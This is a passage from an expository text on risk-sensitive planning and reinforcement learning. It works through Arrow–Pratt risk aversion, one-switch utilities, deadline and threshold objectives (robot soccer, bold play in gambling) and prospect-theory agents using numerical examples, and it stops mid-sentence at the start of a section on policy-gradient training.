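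Suppose λ = −0.03 and γ = 0.9, and at each step an agent can take the bet that wins 10 with probability 55% and otherwise loses 10, measured in current units. The agent refuses at steps 0 to 3, where the size of λγᵗ falls from 0.030 to 0.022, and accepts from step 4, where the size is below 0.020. It would start accepting at step 4 whether it had won or lost until then, though someone who saw it start after a run of losses could easily blame the losses.

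Some algorithms keep λ fixed so that the same rule works at every step. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Expectation* and point out that it optimizes a different objective. Their recursion discounts a certainty equivalent at each step instead of taking one certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return. For a fixed policy and small λ, the gap between the two values is at most proportional to the size of λ. In the example above, an agent that kept λ at −0.03 would never take the bet.

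### Predicting the direction of the shift

For other utilities, the standard tool is the *Arrow–Pratt coefficient* of absolute risk aversion, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

A(x) = −U″(x)/U′(x)

The coefficient is positive where the agent is risk-averse, negative where it is risk-seeking and zero where it is risk-neutral. Dividing by the slope U′ ensures that multiplying U by a positive constant, which changes no decision, doesn't change A either. For small gambles, as Bäuerle and Rieder write, the certainty equivalent is approximately

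mean − ½ × A × variance

The 55% bet has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so an agent should accept it when A is below about 2/99, or 0.020. This agrees with the exact limit for the exponential agent, whose A is k at every total.

The sign of A determines whether the agent likes or dislikes risk, and how A changes with the total determines the direction in which past returns shift its risk-taking. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013) linked A to the premium a person would pay to avoid a gamble, and to the idea of risk aversion that decreases with wealth. If A falls as the total rises, an agent that accepts a gamble at one total also accepts it at every higher total, and it becomes more cautious after losses.

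Logarithmic utility has this property, since A(x) = 1/x. If the 55% bet is its last decision, an agent with a total of 100 accepts, because the bet raises its expected utility from 4.605 to 4.610. An agent with a total of 20 refuses, because the bet would lower its expected utility from 2.996 to 2.907. The choice changes at a total of about 50, where A is again about 0.020. An agent that starts with 100 and loses 80 therefore becomes more careful and refuses a bet it used to accept, because losing another 10 would halve its total.

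A different concave utility reverses the pattern. Let U(x) = −(100 − x)² for totals below 100, so that the agent minimizes its expected squared distance from 100. Then A(x) = 1/(100 − x), which rises with the total. At a total of 20, the bet lowers the expected squared distance from 6,400 to 6,340, so the agent accepts. At 80, the bet would raise it from 400 to 460, so the agent refuses. Its choice switches at a total of 50. Like the previous agent, this one is risk-averse at every total, but a loss makes it bolder rather than more cautious.

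Even the bolder agent accepts only bets that are favourable on average. At its last decision, an agent will take a bet that loses on average only if its utility function has a convex stretch or a jump. Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2011), in *When Ross meets Bell*, list logarithmic and power utilities among the common choices with decreasing risk aversion. An agent with either of these utilities will refuse a losing bet at its last decision, however low its score.

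The coefficient also explains why Koenig and Simmons's risk-seeking agent gambles after a cost of 0.10 but not after a cost of 1.00. Its utility is −√c, where c is the total cost, so A = −1/(2c). The gamble costs 0.07 more on average than the alternative and has a variance of 0.2025, so by the approximation it is worth taking only if A is below −0.69. If the agent gambles after a cost of 0.10, its average total cost is 0.65, which gives A = −0.77. After a cost of 1.00, the average is 1.55, which gives A = −0.32.

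### How often a preference can reverse

An agent with decreasing risk aversion changes its mind at most once about whether to accept a given gamble. When it has to choose between two gambles, it may change its mind more often. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility chooses between these:

- gamble X: equal chances of 3, 6 and 33
- gamble Y: equal chances of 1, 20 and 20

Comparing expected logarithms here is equivalent to comparing the products of the three possible totals. With nothing accumulated, the agent prefers X, by 3 × 6 × 33 = 594 to 1 × 20 × 20 = 400, because it avoids Y's very low payoff of 1. With 10 accumulated, it prefers Y, by 9,900 to 8,944, because of Y's two payoffs of 20. With 200 accumulated, it is so nearly risk-neutral that it prefers X again for its slightly higher mean, by about 9.74 million to 9.73 million.

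In *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk*, Bell (1988) suggested that reasonable people might not behave like this. A utility is *one-switch* if the preference between any two gambles either stays the same at every level of wealth or reverses at a single level. Affine and exponential utilities allow no reversal, so they are sometimes called zero-switch. Only four families allow one reversal but never more. These are quadratic functions, sums of two exponentials, a linear function plus an exponential, and a linear function times an exponential. Denuit and colleagues report that only the linear-plus-exponential family remains if we also require risk aversion at every wealth level and require it to decrease as wealth rises.

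*An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives* (Liu and Koenig, 2008) applies this family to a contestant on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. The contestant can leave with $500,000, or guess between two answers and win either $1,000,000 or $32,000. Guessing pays $516,000 on average. With utility w − 10⁶ × 0.999999^w for a final wealth of w dollars, the contestant should leave if their wealth before the show is below about $1.35 million and guess if it is above. The choice changes because the linear term comes to dominate the exponential term as wealth grows.

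In the second example, the owner of a house with termites makes choices over several steps. Each time, the owner can spend $100 on a home treatment that works 25% of the time, $1,000 on a professional who succeeds 95% of the time, or $10,000 on swapping the house for a clean one. The owner starts with wealth w = 0 and has the utility w − 10⁻⁹ × 0.997^w. Among rules that always choose the same action, the best is to swap houses at once, but trying the home treatment up to twice and swapping houses if both attempts fail is better. The physical situation is the same before each attempt, so the owner can decide when to stop only by keeping track of the money already spent.

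The one-switch property also makes exact planning easier. At very low wealth, the exponential term dominates and one fixed rule from states to actions is optimal. Liu and Koenig's algorithm starts there and works upwards to find the wealth levels at which another plan becomes better. There can be several such levels because the agent may have many plans, but the preference between any two plans reverses at most once. As wealth rises, the agent moves to plans with higher average returns.

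### Risk attitudes before the last decision

The risk-aversion coefficient of U describes the agent's risk attitude at its last decision, after which only U(z) counts. At earlier steps, the agent judges a gamble by its effect on the continuation value, V(s, z), so its local risk attitude depends on how V curves as z changes. V can curve differently from U.

Calculating V takes two steps. The first is to find each plan's expected utility at each z, which means averaging copies of U shifted left or right by the possible future rewards. Averaging keeps a concave curve concave, but it can turn a sudden jump into a gradual slope. The second step is to choose the best plan at each z, so V follows the highest of the plans' curves. Where the best plan changes because two curves cross, the slope of V jumps upwards, giving V a small convex kink even if U is concave everywhere.

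Because of such a kink, a risk-averse agent can accept a bet that loses on average. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has a total of 80 and knows it will later be offered one gamble, with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 45. It would refuse this gamble at 80 but accept it at 85. Before the gamble, it is offered a bet with a 48% chance of winning 5 and a 52% chance of losing 5. If this were its last decision, it would refuse. With the gamble still to come, it accepts, because the bet raises its expected utility from 4.382 to 4.383. Winning the bet would make the later gamble worth taking, and this possibility outweighs both the unfavourable odds and the agent's dislike of risk.

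Future risks that the agent cannot avoid can have the opposite effect. With a total of 60, the same kind of agent accepts the 55% bet of plus or minus 10 if nothing comes afterwards, but refuses it if it must later win or lose 30 on a fair coin toss. Losing the bet would leave it with 50, which the coin toss could reduce to 20. Kimball proved more generally, in *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993), that under conditions that logarithmic and power utilities meet, someone who has to bear an undesirable risk invests less in an independent risky asset.

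In some problems, V does keep the shape of U. It always does with an exponential utility and no discounting, and it does with a power utility in Bäuerle and Rieder's casino game. For a utility of √x, the continuation value is √x times a number that depends only on how many games are left. If each game has a 55% chance of success, the gambler should stake about 19.8% of their capital however many games remain, which is $19.80 with a capital of $100 and $3.96 with a capital of $20.

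When V and U differ, an observer can't infer an agent's utility from one early choice. The agent that took the 48% bet looked risk-seeking, although its utility was logarithmic. To predict what an agent will do before the last step, the observer has to know its remaining opportunities as well as its score.

### Utility shapes and their predicted shifts

At the final decision, U alone determines the agent's attitude to risk. The table gives the coefficient for some common shapes of U, with k and D positive, and the effect of a lower total.

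| Utility of the total x | Arrow–Pratt coefficient | Effect of a lower total at the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | None, always risk-neutral |
| −e^(−kx) | k | None, always equally risk-averse |
| e^(kx) | −k | None, always equally risk-seeking |
| ln x, for x > 0 | 1/x | More cautious |
| √x, for x > 0 | 1/(2x) | More cautious |
| x − De^(−kx) | Falls from k towards 0 as x rises | More cautious |
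| −(c − x)², for x < c | 1/(c − x) | Less cautious, but still refuses losing bets |
| x², for x > 0 | −1/x | More risk-seeking |
| −√(−x), for x < 0 | 1/(2x), which is negative | Less risk-seeking |
| Step at a target | Undefined | Gambles if the total is below the target |
| S-shaped around a reference point | Negative below the point, positive above | Risk-seeking if the total is below the point |

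## Targets and deadlines

A *threshold objective* rewards an agent only for reaching a target. Its utility function is a step, flat on both sides of the target, so we can't use the Arrow–Pratt coefficient to predict how the agent's attitude to risk will shift. In many problems with a deadline, the agent should gamble when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead. This common rule of thumb fails when the odds are good and there is plenty of time. Even where it works, an agent that is further behind doesn't always stake more.

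### A soccer team with three plays

In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007) studied threshold objectives for teams of soccer-playing robots. Programmers had tuned the robots' tactics by hand, with rules such as playing aggressively when losing with less than a minute left. McMillen and Veloso instead calculated when the team should switch tactics.

In their simplified model, a match lasts a fixed number of steps, and at each step the team chooses one of three plays:

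| Play | Team scores | Opponents score | No goal | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | −0.01 |

The accumulated return z is the goal difference. At the end, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The balanced play always has the highest expected goal difference, but to maximize the expected outcome, a team has to plan backwards from the end using the augmented state. The table gives the value of each play in the last two steps, assuming the team plays optimally afterwards.

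| Steps left | Goal difference | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 | Offensive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 | Balanced |
| 1 | +1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Defensive |
| 2 | −1 | −0.725 | −0.6875 | −0.7475 | Offensive |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0115 | −0.13 | −0.0052 | Balanced |
| 2 | +1 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.9606 | Defensive |

When the team is a goal down with one step left, it can change the result only by scoring. The offensive play has a 25% chance of turning the loss into a tie, so its value is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75. The opponents' 50% chance of scoring does not lower this value, because the team is already losing. When the team is a goal ahead, only conceding can hurt it, and the defensive play makes that least likely.

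With two steps left, the calculation uses the best values from the last step. If the scores are level, the balanced play is worth 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.05 × (−0.75) + 0.9 × 0 = 0.0115. This is above zero, even though no play gives the team an advantage in goals, because the team can protect its lead if it scores and attack if it concedes.

### When to switch plays

The same probabilities give a rule for choosing a play at any score and time. Let g be how much a goal for the team would raise the continuation value, and l how much a goal for the opponents would lower it. Compared with no goal, the balanced play adds 0.05g − 0.05l on average, the offensive play adds 0.25g − 0.5l, and the defensive play adds 0.01g − 0.02l. The offensive play is therefore better than the balanced one when g is more than 2.25 times l, and the defensive play is better than the balanced one when l is more than 1.33 times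 g.

Early in a long match with the scores close, scoring would help a team about as much as conceding would hurt it, so the balanced play is best. Near the end, a team that is one goal down has much more to gain from scoring than to lose from conceding. By the same calculation, it should attack with six steps left, when the gain from scoring (g) is 2.28 times the loss from conceding (l), but not with seven, when g is 2.24 times l. A team that is two goals down should already be attacking with seven steps left.

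McMillen and Veloso's full solution for 120 steps has the same pattern. The team attacks when it is well behind, defends when it is well ahead and plays balanced when the score is close. As time runs out, it switches to attacking or defending at smaller deficits or leads.

The value of a tie also affects when a team should take risks. If a tie were worth no more than a loss, a team that was level with one step left should choose the offensive play, which wins 25% of the time, over the balanced play, which wins only 5%. With three points for a win and one for a tie, as in many soccer leagues, the balanced play is slightly better, averaging 1.05 points to the offensive play's 1.00.

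### Results over a whole match

Over 120 steps, the best policy has an expected outcome of 0.1457. It wins about 50% of matches, loses 35% and ties 15%. A team that always plays balanced wins 44.2%, loses 44.2% and ties the rest, so its expected outcome is 0. Every offensive or defensive step lowers the expected goal difference, so the best policy gets better results with a worse goal difference on average.

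McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 models with random probabilities in which the opponents were more likely to score than the team, whatever the team did. Policies that maximized expected goal difference had an average outcome of −0.0659, while policies that took account of score and time averaged 0.1971. They describe this as winning "with high probability" against superior opponents, which overstates the result, since an average of 0.1971 means that wins exceed losses by about 20 percentage points. McMillen and Veloso also varied the opponents' strength in the original model and found that taking account of the score helped most when the teams were about equally good.

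The opponents in these models never react to the score, as McMillen and Veloso acknowledge, and part of the team's advantage comes from this. If both teams had the same plays and used the score equally well, neither could expect to win more often than the other.

### What the team loses without the score

A team that chose its plays by the clock alone, ignoring the score, could not average better than 0. Under every play, the opponents are at least as likely to score as the team, so the team could not win more often than it lost. Over 120 steps, it would miss the entire 0.1457 that a team can gain by responding to the score.

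A Markov policy has slightly more information, because the model's ordinary state records whether the previous step produced a goal and who scored it. In a two-step match that starts level, the result of the first step is the score, so a Markov policy can obtain the full 0.0115. In a long match, the previous step reveals little about the score.

Taking the score into account matters most near the end of a match. A team that is a goal down and plays balanced instead of attacking loses 0.20 in expected outcome with one step left, but only 0.002 with six. In *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, McMillen (2009) calculated how much ignoring the score at a single step hurts a team, for each step of a 120-step match, and found that it hurts much more late in the match than early on.

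A planner can use this to save computation. On 60 of the random models, the exact solution had an average outcome of 0.1699 and needed 43,200 augmented states. A "lazy" plan, which ignored the score for the first 40 steps and used it for the remaining 80, achieved 0.1612 with fewer than half as many states. Reconsidering the play only once every 15 steps throughout the match took much less computation than either, but the average outcome fell to 0.0957.

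Sometimes an agent can't observe its score at all. McMillen studied reCAPTCHA, a service that showed web users distorted words from scanned documents and used their answers to transcribe the text. Each user normally got one known word, as a check, and one unknown word. McMillen considered letting the service send two unknown words instead, which would double the speed but make it easier for malicious users to introduce errors. If a document had a deadline and the service was behind schedule, it might accept that risk. But the service can't observe which of its transcriptions are correct, so it has to estimate how far behind it is.

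### A gambler with two dollars

The soccer team picks from three fixed gambles. In other problems, the agent also decides how much to stake, as IBM's program Watson did when it wagered on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

Suppose a gambler has $2 and wants at least $6 after four plays. On each play, the gambler can stake any whole number of dollars up to their current capital, with a 40% chance of winning that amount and a 60% chance of losing it. Every dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, so a gambler who maximized expected money would never bet. But this gambler must bet to have any chance of reaching $6.

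The table shows the best chance of reaching $6 with up to three plays left:

| Capital | 1 play left | 2 plays left | 3 plays left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| $2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| $3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.496 |
| $5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With four plays left and $2, the gambler has three options:

- Staking $2 leads to $4 or nothing, so the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.496 = 0.1984.
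- Staking $1 leads to $3 or $1, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.1984.
- Staking nothing leaves $2 with three plays to go, so the chance is 0.16.

The first two are tied. One bet is twice as large as the other, but the gambler has no reason to prefer either.

### Bold play

The mathematician Lester Dubins and the statistician Leonard Savage developed a general theory of such problems in their 1965 book *How to Gamble if You Must*. Shepp (2009) explains the "must" with a story in which the gambler owes money to the mafia, who will kill anyone who doesn't repay in full, so keeping half the money is no better than losing it all.

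Dubins and Savage called their solution *bold play*. The gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, summarizes their result that no strategy has a better chance of reaching the goal if bets pay even money, the chance of winning each bet is below one half, and there is no limit on stakes or time.

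A gambler using bold play to reach $6 stakes $1 when holding $1, $2 at $2, $3 at $3, $2 at $4 and $1 at $5. The stake is largest halfway to the goal. Up to that point, the gambler stakes everything, so a gambler with $1 stakes less than one with $3 despite being further behind. Above the halfway point, the stake shrinks because a larger one would overshoot the goal.

The advantage of bold play follows from the cost of betting. Suppose the gambler starts with $2 and continues until they have either $0 or $6. Let P be the chance of success and S the expected total of all stakes. Expected final wealth is 6P, and it must equal the starting $2 minus the average loss of 20 cents per dollar staked:

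6P = 2 − 0.2S

The best strategy is therefore the one that stakes the least in total. Bold play stakes $3.68 on average and succeeds 21.1% of the time. Betting $1 at a time, which gamblers call timid play, stakes $6.39 on average and succeeds 12.0% of the time. With ten-cent bets, the chance of success is about one in 11 million. Many small bets expose the money to the unfavourable odds repeatedly, even though they feel safer.

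A limit of four plays lowers the success rate of bold play from 21.1% to 19.84%, but no other strategy does better within that limit. Yao (2007) proved in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* that bold play remains optimal with a limited number of plays if the chance of winning is at most one half and a winning bet pays no more than even money. Yao also showed that this condition is necessary, so bold play is not always the best way to meet a deadline when bets pay more than even money.

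### Other ways to be bold

Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a chapter of an online probability text, describes infinitely many optimal strategies besides bold play. In one of them, a gambler with less than half the target plays boldly to reach half, and a gambler with exactly half stakes everything. Above half, the gambler plays boldly to reach the full target, but never stakes so much that a loss would take them below half.

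For the $6 goal, this means betting $1 at $1, $2, $4 and $5, and $3 at $3. The success rate is the same 21.1%, and the first bet is the $1 bet that tied with the $2 bet in the four-play problem. The strategy makes the same bets as timid play until the gambler reaches $3.

A casino's limit on stakes can make bold play a mistake. Suppose the goal is $100, no bet may exceed $30 and the gambler has $49. Bold play stakes the full $30. A loss leaves $19, which three wins in a row raise to $38, $68 and $98, so the gambler needs a fourth. If the first bet had been $29, a loss would have left $20, and three wins would raise that to $40, $70 and $100. When the chance of winning each bet is low enough, needing one fewer win after a loss makes the smaller stake better. Schweinsberg explains that David Heath, William Pruitt and William Sudderth had already found failures of this kind when the chance of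 winning is very low. He proved that bold play fails at every unfavourable chance of winning if the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal. It remains optimal if the limit is exactly a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on of the goal.

### Fair and favourable odds

If the gambler wins half the time, bets cost nothing on average, and the equation for the $2 gambler becomes 6P = 2. The chance of success is one third whether the gambler bets boldly, bets timidly or mixes the two. Ross (1972) notes in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* that at fair odds any strategy is optimal as long as it never stakes more than it needs to reach the goal. Staking more is wasteful because money above the goal has no value. The gambler also has to keep playing until they reach the goal or go broke.

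If the chance of winning is 60%, each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so 6P = 2 + 0.2S. The gambler should therefore stake as much as possible in total, by making many small bets. The table compares bold play with $1 bets for a gambler who starts with $2, wants $6 and has no deadline.

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play | $1 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.1% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
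| 60% | 47.4% | 60.9% |

Ross proved that betting the minimum each time is optimal when the odds are fair or favourable. When the odds are unfavourable, it is the worst of the strategies that keep betting and never overshoot the goal. This follows from considering the game from the opponent's side, since the gambler's losses are the opponent's winnings. By the same argument, bold play is the worst strategy when the odds are favourable.

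If the casino allows smaller bets, the gambler with a 60% chance of winning each bet can do better. Fifty-cent bets give a 80.9% chance of reaching the target, and ten-cent bets give a 99.97% chance. As Random's chapter shows, there is no optimal strategy if bets can be arbitrarily small, because a smaller bet always brings the chance of reaching the target closer to 100%.

This gambler should take the smallest risks available, even though they have only a third of the money they need and care only about reaching the goal. Whether an agent behind its target should take large risks depends partly on whether it can expect to catch up by taking small ones repeatedly.

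A gambler who doesn't know the odds can't tell whether to bet boldly or timidly. Small bets let the gambler estimate the odds before risking much. In *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974) found strategies that come close to the best possible success rate whatever the true chance of winning.

### How deadlines encourage large risks

A deadline may leave too little time for small bets to reach a target. At fair odds, a gambler with $2 and four plays can reach $6 with $1 bets only by winning all four, which has a 6.25% chance. Bold play, which bets everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less, succeeds 31.25% of the time. Without the deadline, either strategy would succeed one third of the time.

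Even at favourable odds, a short deadline can require large stakes. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman worked out how a gambler who can bet any fraction of their money can maximise the chance of reaching a goal within n plays. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of wins and losses. At even-money payouts, guaranteeing success in any one of them costs 1/2ⁿ of the goal. The gambler should therefore cover as many sequences as they can afford, starting with the most likely.

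Four plays can produce 16 sequences of wins and losses, and a gambler who starts with a third of the goal can reach it in at most five of them. If the chance of winning each bet is 60%, the five most likely sequences are four wins, with probability 0.1296, and the four sequences with exactly one loss, with probability 0.0864 each. The best chance of success is their sum, 47.52%. For a gambler with $2 and a goal of $6, one strategy that achieves this begins by staking $1 on the first play and, after a win, $1.50 of the resulting $3 on the second.

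Breiman also studied long-run betting. Betting everything on every play leads to almost certain bankruptcy, even at favourable odds. Capital grows fastest in the long run if the gambler always stakes a fixed fraction of it, equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here that is 20%, or 40 cents on the first play. Even four wins in a row would turn $2 into only $4.15, so a gambler who followed this strategy would be certain to miss the goal.

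A safe source of income also changes the best strategy. Ross considered a gambler who can work instead of betting and wants to reach a goal in the shortest expected time. If the odds are unfavourable, the best plan is to work every time. If the gambler can work only when broke, bold play is best.

Ross's worker has no deadline, but a deadline can change whether someone should gamble. Suppose someone with $2 needs $6 and can, at each step, either earn $1 or bet any whole number of dollars with a 40% chance of winning. With four steps left, they should work at every step, which guarantees $6. With three steps left, work alone gets them only to $5, so they have to gamble at some point, and their best chance of reaching $6 drops to 40%.

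### When every action is equally good

An agent with a threshold objective has no reason to prefer one action to another when its target is already secure or out of reach. In the soccer model, this happens when the goal difference is larger than the number of steps left. With two steps left, a team that is three goals up will win whatever it does, and a team that is three goals down will lose.

The $2 gambler, whose goal is $6, can also reach positions where betting doesn't affect their success. With $1 and two plays left, they can reach at most $4, so it makes no difference whether they bet. With $8, they can stake up to $2 and still have the $6 they need, but a larger stake would put the goal at risk again.

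In these positions, a team that can no longer tie has no reason to keep the defeat small, and a gambler who can no longer reach the target has no reason to save what is left. An agent's behaviour then depends on how its program chooses between equally good actions. McMillen and Veloso's agent chooses the balanced play by default, but the offensive play would be equally optimal, even though it would concede more goals for no benefit.

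Near these regions, the agent does have a preference, but it can be very weak. With two steps left and a lead of two goals, the defensive play is worth 0.9996, the balanced play 0.999 and the offensive play 0.99. Choosing the balanced play over the defensive one leads to an average of six more ties per 10,000 matches. A planner that knows the probabilities can calculate this difference exactly, but an agent that learned only from the results of its matches would need a great many matches to detect it.

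A designer who cares about the margin as well as the result can include both in the objective. McMillen studied an objective that trades off the chance of winning against the margin of victory. Suppose the team's final value is the usual 1, 0 or −1 plus a weight w times the goal difference. With any positive w, the team chooses the balanced play once the result is settled, because that play has the highest expected goal difference.

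A larger weight w also changes the team's choices while the result is still open. With one step left and the team a goal down, the offensive play raises the expected outcome by 0.20 compared with the balanced play but is 0.25 goals worse on average, so the team attacks only if w is below 0.8. When the team is a goal up, the defensive play raises the expected outcome by 0.03 and is 0.01 goals worse on average, so the team defends if w is below 3. If w is between 0.8 and 3, the team still defends a one-goal lead in the last step but doesn't attack when it is a goal down.

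## Gains and losses around a reference point

A threshold objective does not measure how far the agent finishes above or below its target. Prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of human choice, also singles out one level of return, the *reference point*, but every further unit of gain or loss still affects the agent's score. An agent with this objective may accept bets that lose on average when it is behind, as threshold agents often do. Unlike them, it is most cautious near the reference point and becomes less cautious once it is well ahead.

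### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky published the original theory in 1979. The later version, from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, is the one that researchers have brought into reinforcement learning. With the reference point at zero and the usual parameters, the utility of a total return x is:

- U(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more
- U(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is negative

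The exponent makes the curve flatten in both directions away from zero, so it is concave for gains and convex for losses. A gain of 10 is worth 7.59 and a gain of 20 is worth 13.96, which is less than twice as much. The factor of 2.25 makes the curve steeper for losses, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. A loss of 10 is worth −17.07, so it outweighs a gain of 10.

The full theory also distorts probabilities. Without that distortion, an agent that applies U to its total return is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and the backward recursion on the augmented state works as before.

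### One bet at three standings

Suppose the agent's final decision is whether to take a bet that wins or loses 10. The table shows the utility of each outcome at three levels of accumulated return, and the chance of winning above which the agent accepts the bet.

| Accumulated return | Decline | Win | Lose | Accepts if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −17.07 | 0 | −31.41 | 45.7% |
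| 0 | 0 | 7.59 | −17.07 | 69.2% |
| +10 | 7.59 | 13.96 | 0 | 54.3% |

At −10, winning would raise the agent's utility by 17.07, while losing would lower it by only 14.34, because the second ten points of loss reduce utility less than the first ten. The agent therefore accepts some bets that lose on average. Loss aversion does not affect this choice because none of the three outcomes is a gain, so the factor of 2.25 multiplies all the utilities and cancels out.

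When the agent's accumulated return is zero, the bet can end in a gain or a loss. Losing hurts 2.25 times as much as winning helps, so the agent needs a 69.2% chance of winning to accept. At +10, a lost bet only returns the agent to zero, so loss aversion doesn't apply. The agent then needs a 54.3% chance, which is above 50% only because its value function is mildly concave for gains.

The effect of a loss therefore depends on the agent's accumulated return before it. An agent that drops from zero to −10 becomes bolder, but one that drops from +10 to zero becomes more cautious. If the bet has a 60% chance of winning, the agent accepts it at −10 or +10 but refuses it at zero.

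### The stake and the deficit

Multiplying the accumulated return and the stake by the same positive number scales all the utilities by a common factor, so decisions depend only on the ratio of the stake to the accumulated return. An agent that is 100 behind treats a bet of 10 the same way an agent that is 10 behind treats a bet of 1. The next table keeps the stake at 10 and varies the accumulated return.

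| Accumulated return | Accepts if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| −100 | 49.7% |
| −20 | 48.4% |
| −10 | 45.7% |
| −5 | 53.0% |
| −1 | 64.0% |
| 0 | 69.2% |
| +5 | 66.6% |
| +10 | 54.3% |
| +20 | 51.6% |
| +100 | 50.3% |

The agent accepts the worst odds when a win would bring it exactly back to zero. With a stake of 10, if the agent is only 5 behind, half of a win recovers the loss and the other half is a gain, which counts for much less. At this stake, the agent accepts bets with negative expected value only if it is more than about 6.6 behind. If it is 100 behind, it accepts such bets only when their expected value is slightly below zero, because its utility curve is almost straight over the range the bet can affect.

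These figures are for a reference point that stays at zero. If it moved to the current total after every step, the agent would always be neither ahead nor behind, so it would always require 69.2%.

### Judging each reward separately

Some prospect-theory algorithms don't account for what the agent has already won or lost, because they don't apply the value function to the whole return. The agent in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2022) maximizes a sum of prospect-theory values, one for each reward. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) evaluates the next cost together with the estimated value of the next state, which covers the rest of the episode but not earlier gains or losses.

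An agent that values each reward separately needs a 69.2% chance of winning to take the ±10 bet, whatever its score. If it wins 10 and then loses 10, it values the episode at 7.59 − 17.07 = −9.48, while an agent that applies the value function to the total return values it at 0.

The per-reward version is easier to solve because it doesn't need the score, but an agent built with it never chases its losses, so a designer can't use it to imitate people who do.

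### Weighting the probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory replaces each probability p with a *decision weight* before averaging the utilities. A common formula is

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.65, a 1% chance counts as 4.7%, a 50% chance as 44% and a 99% chance as 93%. When there are several possible gains, the formula applies to the probability of doing at least that well, and for losses to the probability of doing at least that badly. The weight of a single outcome is the difference between two such values.

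Suppose an agent can choose between $100 for certain and a 1% chance of $10,000. Under the value function alone, the certain $100 is worth 57.5 and the gamble 33.1, so the agent takes the $100. With probability weighting, the gamble is worth 155 and the agent takes it instead. If the amounts are losses, both preferences reverse. This fits the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman reported from experiments, in which people are risk-averse about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk-seeking about likely losses and unlikely gains.

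For a single ±10 bet at the last decision, weighting exaggerates the earlier pattern. The agent now accepts if its chance of winning is above 33% when it is at −10, 78% at zero and 67% at +10. But weighting can have the opposite effect on a plan the agent makes in advance. Suppose it must take one fair bet of ±10 and may then take a second. The table gives the value of each plan, judged before the first bet.

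| Plan | Value without weighting | Value with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Never bet again | −4.74 | −4.16 |
| Bet again only after a win | −5.04 | −3.39 |
| Bet again only after a loss | −4.06 | −5.88 |
| Always bet again | −4.36 | −5.12 |

Without probability weighting, the best plan is to bet again after a loss and stop after a win. With weighting, the best of these four plans is to bet again after a win and stop after a loss. This plan gives a 25% chance of +20, which weighting raises to 29%, and a 50% chance of −10, which weighting lowers to 44%. Betting again only after a loss gives a 25% chance of −20, which weighting also raises.

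Agents with the same value function can either chase losses or cut them, depending on how they treat probabilities. After the first bet, an agent that judged the second bet on its own would want to abandon its original plan. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) describes this conflict in a gambler who enters a casino with one strategy and wants to switch once play begins.

### When the best policy has to randomize

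Probability weighting can make a random mixture of two policies better than either one. Lepel and Barakat give an example with a single choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 1.5. Utility equals reward, and the weighting function puts half of the total weight on the best 10% of outcomes:

- Always taking the certain reward is worth 1.
- Always gambling is worth 1.08.
- Gambling 20% of the time is worth 1.19.

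If the agent gambles in a fifth of episodes, it gets 1.5 in a tenth of all episodes, enough to fill the heavily weighted top 10%. Gambling more often adds more zeros, while the extra wins fall outside the top 10% and count for much less.

With probability weighting, even an agent with an exponential utility may need to know its accumulated return when it chooses between risks. In Lepel and Barakat's counterexample, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Its utility is 1 − e^(−x/2), and the weighting function is the same as in the previous example.

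With true probabilities, this agent takes the certain 1 at either score. With weighting, its best policy takes the certain 1 after a first reward of 0 but gambles 40% of the time after a first reward of 1. This policy is worth 0.625, compared with 0.616 for the best policy that ignores the score, which gambles 40% of the time in both cases. The weighting puts heavy emphasis on a total of 3, which the agent can reach only if its first reward was 1.

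An agent that can randomize still needs to remember only its accumulated return, because a prospect-theory value depends only on the distribution of the final total. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) reports a similar result from 2017 for casino gamblers. For any stopping rule that uses the whole history without randomizing, some randomized rule that doesn't use that history has the same value. Some randomized rules are also strictly better than every rule that doesn't randomize.

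### Training an agent on the whole return

Backward planning fails under probability weighting because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among everything that could have happened in the episode, including outcomes the agent can no longer reach. Lepel and Barakat therefore adjust the policy directly, with a *policy gradient* method that makes the actions from successful episodes more likely:

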